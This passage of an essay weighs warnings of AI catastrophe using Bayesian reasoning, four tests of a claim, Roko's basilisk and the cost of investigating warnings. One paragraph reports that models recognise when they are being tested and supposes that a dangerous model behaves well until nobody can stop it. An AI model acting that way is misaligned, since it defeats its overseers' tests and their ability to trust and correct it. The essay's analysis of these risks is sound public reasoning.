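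The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is a less clear case. In July, just after receiving the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, he announced he would work on safety at OpenAI. Gowers says that Tsimerman also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked, so he may have felt he was giving up less than his colleagues thought. The move could also have paid well. Huxiu's *菲尔兹奖得主Jacob Tsimerman宣布加盟OpenAI安全部门* (2026), a Chinese report on his decision, puts pay for senior scientists at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $1.5 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $350,000 for tenured professors. He was also only taking leave from his university, according to Cohen's *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI* (2026).

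But the decision brought him harsh criticism, according to Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik*. The institute he announced in September has no ties to any company. He told Be Giant, in *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, that the institute wasn't interested in credit and would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem before it opened.

### What a motive can show

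Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. LaBossiere describes an extreme case in which AI executives don't believe their own warnings that AI will kill everyone, but the warnings are true anyway.

The motive behind a warning affects how much the warning counts as evidence. Someone with a 10% credence that AI will cause a catastrophe might hear a warning from a company about to sell shares. She thinks there is an 80% chance the company would issue it if the danger were real, and a 60% chance if it weren't. By Bayes' theorem, her credence should rise to about 13%. If the warning had instead come from an employee who gave up shares to make it, she might put those chances at 20% and 5%, and her credence should rise to about 31%. A warning that the company was equally likely to issue either way should leave her credence at 10% rather than lower it, because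 the company's motive isn't evidence against the danger.

The figure of 31% is too high if she is thinking of resignations in the news. AI companies employ thousands of people. If one in a thousand would resign with a warning even without any danger, there would be five such resignations among 5,000 employees.

Giving up money also shows that a person is sincere, but a sincere person can be wrong. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". As Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes, he didn't say specifically why he was leaving, so readers have little to check.

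### Four tests of a warning

Motives are hard to know, so we need tests that mostly don't depend on them. The table applies four questions to two easy cases, Yudkowsky's stranger with magic powers and an astronomer who reports that an asteroid is heading for Earth.

| | The stranger | The astronomer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the probability have support apart from the stakes? | No | Yes, measurements of the orbit |
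| Do the stakes grow when people doubt the claim? | Yes, he can name a larger number | No, they depend on the asteroid's size |
| Could an observation lower the estimate? | Hardly, since he can explain away any failure | Yes, further measurements could |
| Does the person asking gain? | Yes, five dollars | Perhaps, if her budget grows |

The astronomer's warning may be true even if she does badly on the last question. A gain is therefore a reason to check a claim more carefully, but not enough to reject it.

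AI risk does fairly well on the first question, up to a point. The break-ins of 2026 would be evidence about how AI agents behave even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Newport accepts that some agents are dangerous, namely those that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and without the usual restrictions. But Newport denies, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence, and the break-ins don't show that they can.

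Benthall also questions two common stories about how AI could kill everyone. In one, it helps somebody design a virus, and in the other, it sets off nuclear weapons. Whether either could really kill everyone is a question for virologists or experts on nuclear war, and he doesn't think AI researchers have established the answer. He would expect people who believe the virus story to worry just as much about weak public health institutions.

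This is a good criticism of estimates that rest on AI research alone. Say there is a 50% chance that a future system will try to kill everyone, and a 20% chance that it will succeed if it tries. The risk is then 10%. If virologists and other experts showed that the chance of success should be 2%, the risk would fall to 1%, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

Benthall also argues that if a supervirus is possible, people might eventually make one without AI. But AI could still matter a great deal if it led to one sooner, because there would be less time to prepare vaccines and other defences.

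The second question separates the main argument about AI from Pascal's mugging. About eight billion lives are at stake, and this number stays the same when somebody doubts the probability. The Singularity Institute's defender answered its critics without raising the number of lives at stake. People who respond to doubts by adding the inhabitants of future galaxies to the count do worse on this test. Since a probability is as easy to raise as a payoff, we should also ask whether an estimate went up because of new evidence.

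Asteroids set a high standard for the third question. In February 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 3%. Within about a week, further observations had reduced it to less than one in 10,000.

Estimates of AI risk can't fall that fast, and survival is weak evidence against them. If you think the risk over the next ten years is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, and humanity survives, your credence in the higher figure should fall only from 50% to 47%. It is also unclear what would count as a correct prediction. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic engineer, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall reasonably asks what the "similarly bad" outcomes would be.

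Testing the models should be more informative, but Coxon told Axios that the models recognise when people are testing them. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. If a safe model passes a test 99% of the time and a dangerous one passes half the time, a pass lowers your estimate to about 5%. If a dangerous model recognises the test and behaves well, it passes as often as a safe one, and your estimate stays at 10%. People who expect a dangerous AI to behave well until nobody can stop it can therefore discount almost any good result. They may be right to do so, but it makes their warning hard to refute.

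Researchers might get around this by looking inside the models. Tsimerman wants his institute to study how to tell, from the numbers that make up a neural network, what it has learned and how it makes decisions. If this worked, the results could raise or lower the estimate. Some narrower warnings are already easy to check. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that OpenAI's method of trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these are growing in scale as systems become more capable. Outsiders can check this by recording the failures.

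The answers to the fourth question are the most mixed. Coxon lost money by warning people, while the companies may gain or lose. Safety researchers outside the companies tend to get more funding when people are worried, and some of it comes from the companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which is worth more than $10 million. OpenAI has also given $7.5 million to a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created for independent research. A researcher who depends on such grants has a reason to say the danger is serious, but also a reason not to offend the companies that may be causing it.

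The critics have interests too. Benthall, who develops software for studying groups of AI agents, admits that he may benefit from fear about AI. LaBossiere points out that he is helping to keep the claim in the headlines by writing about it. Newport mentioned billions of deaths in the title of his September essay, which presumably attracted readers for the same reason Coxon's post did.

### Roko's basilisk

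Both objections apply fully to a claim about AI that a user called Roko posted in 2010 on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had founded. The claim is roughly that a powerful AI might one day punish people who knew it could exist but didn't help to build it, so people should help. It became known as *Roko's basilisk*, after a legendary reptile that could kill with a glance. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea for several years. According to Forward Future, a newsletter hostile to Anthropic, he considered it an "information hazard", meaning that merely learning about it could harm people.

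The many-gods objection applies because a different AI might punish the people who did help. Nobody has evidence about which AI is more probable, and the punishments could be equally large. The exploitation objection applies because anyone can easily make the threat, lengthen the punishment if the listener hesitates, and then ask for a donation to an AI project. A policy of ignoring such threats works well here, since the AI would have a reason to make the threat only if people were likely to give in. Once the AI existed, punishing people couldn't change whether they had helped. Roko's argument therefore depends on something like timeless decision theory, in which the AI carries out the threat because people in the past could predict that it would.

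The basilisk also does badly on the four tests. Only the story supports its probability, and the punishment can grow without limit. It is hard to think of an observation that would count against an AI that doesn't exist yet, and whoever asks for help building the AI would gain.

The usual warning about AI is that an AI that escaped human control could kill people whether or not they had heard of the danger, as an asteroid could. The basilisk would punish only people who knew about it, so anyone who takes it seriously has a reason to keep it secret, although the ban made it famous. The usual warning also gives people a reason not to help build powerful AI, which is the opposite of what the basilisk recommends.

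### The cost of ignoring every warning

Someone tired of such claims could decide to ignore all warnings of catastrophe, but other people could exploit that policy too. In a comment on Newport's *Dear AI Companies*, a blog post about his June essay, a reader pointed out that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew their products posed grave risks and went to great lengths to hide this. If everyone had already decided to dismiss warnings about the climate, the companies would not have needed to hide the risks. A company with a dangerous product could even publish absurdly exaggerated warnings about it so that people would ignore the accurate ones.

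Investigating warnings costs much less than acting on all of them. Suppose a government hears 1,000 warnings, each about a disaster that would kill a million people, and exactly one is true. Acting on all of them at $1 billion each would cost $1 trillion, or $1 million for each life saved. If the government spent $1 million investigating each warning and then acted only on the true one, the total would be $2 billion, or $2,000 for each life saved.

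This assumes that the investigations always find the truth, and liars could still undermine the policy by making more false warnings. If there were 4,000 warnings for every true one, the policy would cost $5,000 per life saved, about what a good charity spends to save a life. The government could use the four questions to decide which warnings to investigate, since asking them costs far less than $1 million.

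It could also penalise people who issue false warnings. LaBossiere imagines a neighbour who says that the project in his house might blow up the whole neighbourhood. LaBossiere thinks the other residents should stop him unless they know he is wrong. Unlike a mugger who gets paid for his threat, the neighbour loses his project by talking about the danger, so he has no reason to invent it. Newport similarly proposes compulsory risk assessments before AI companies release their models, so that the government can call the bluff of any company that boasts about how destructive its products are.

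But if the government assessed only the companies that issued warnings, the others would learn to keep quiet, as the fossil fuel companies did. So it would have to assess every company with sufficiently powerful models, including those that say there is nothing to worry about.
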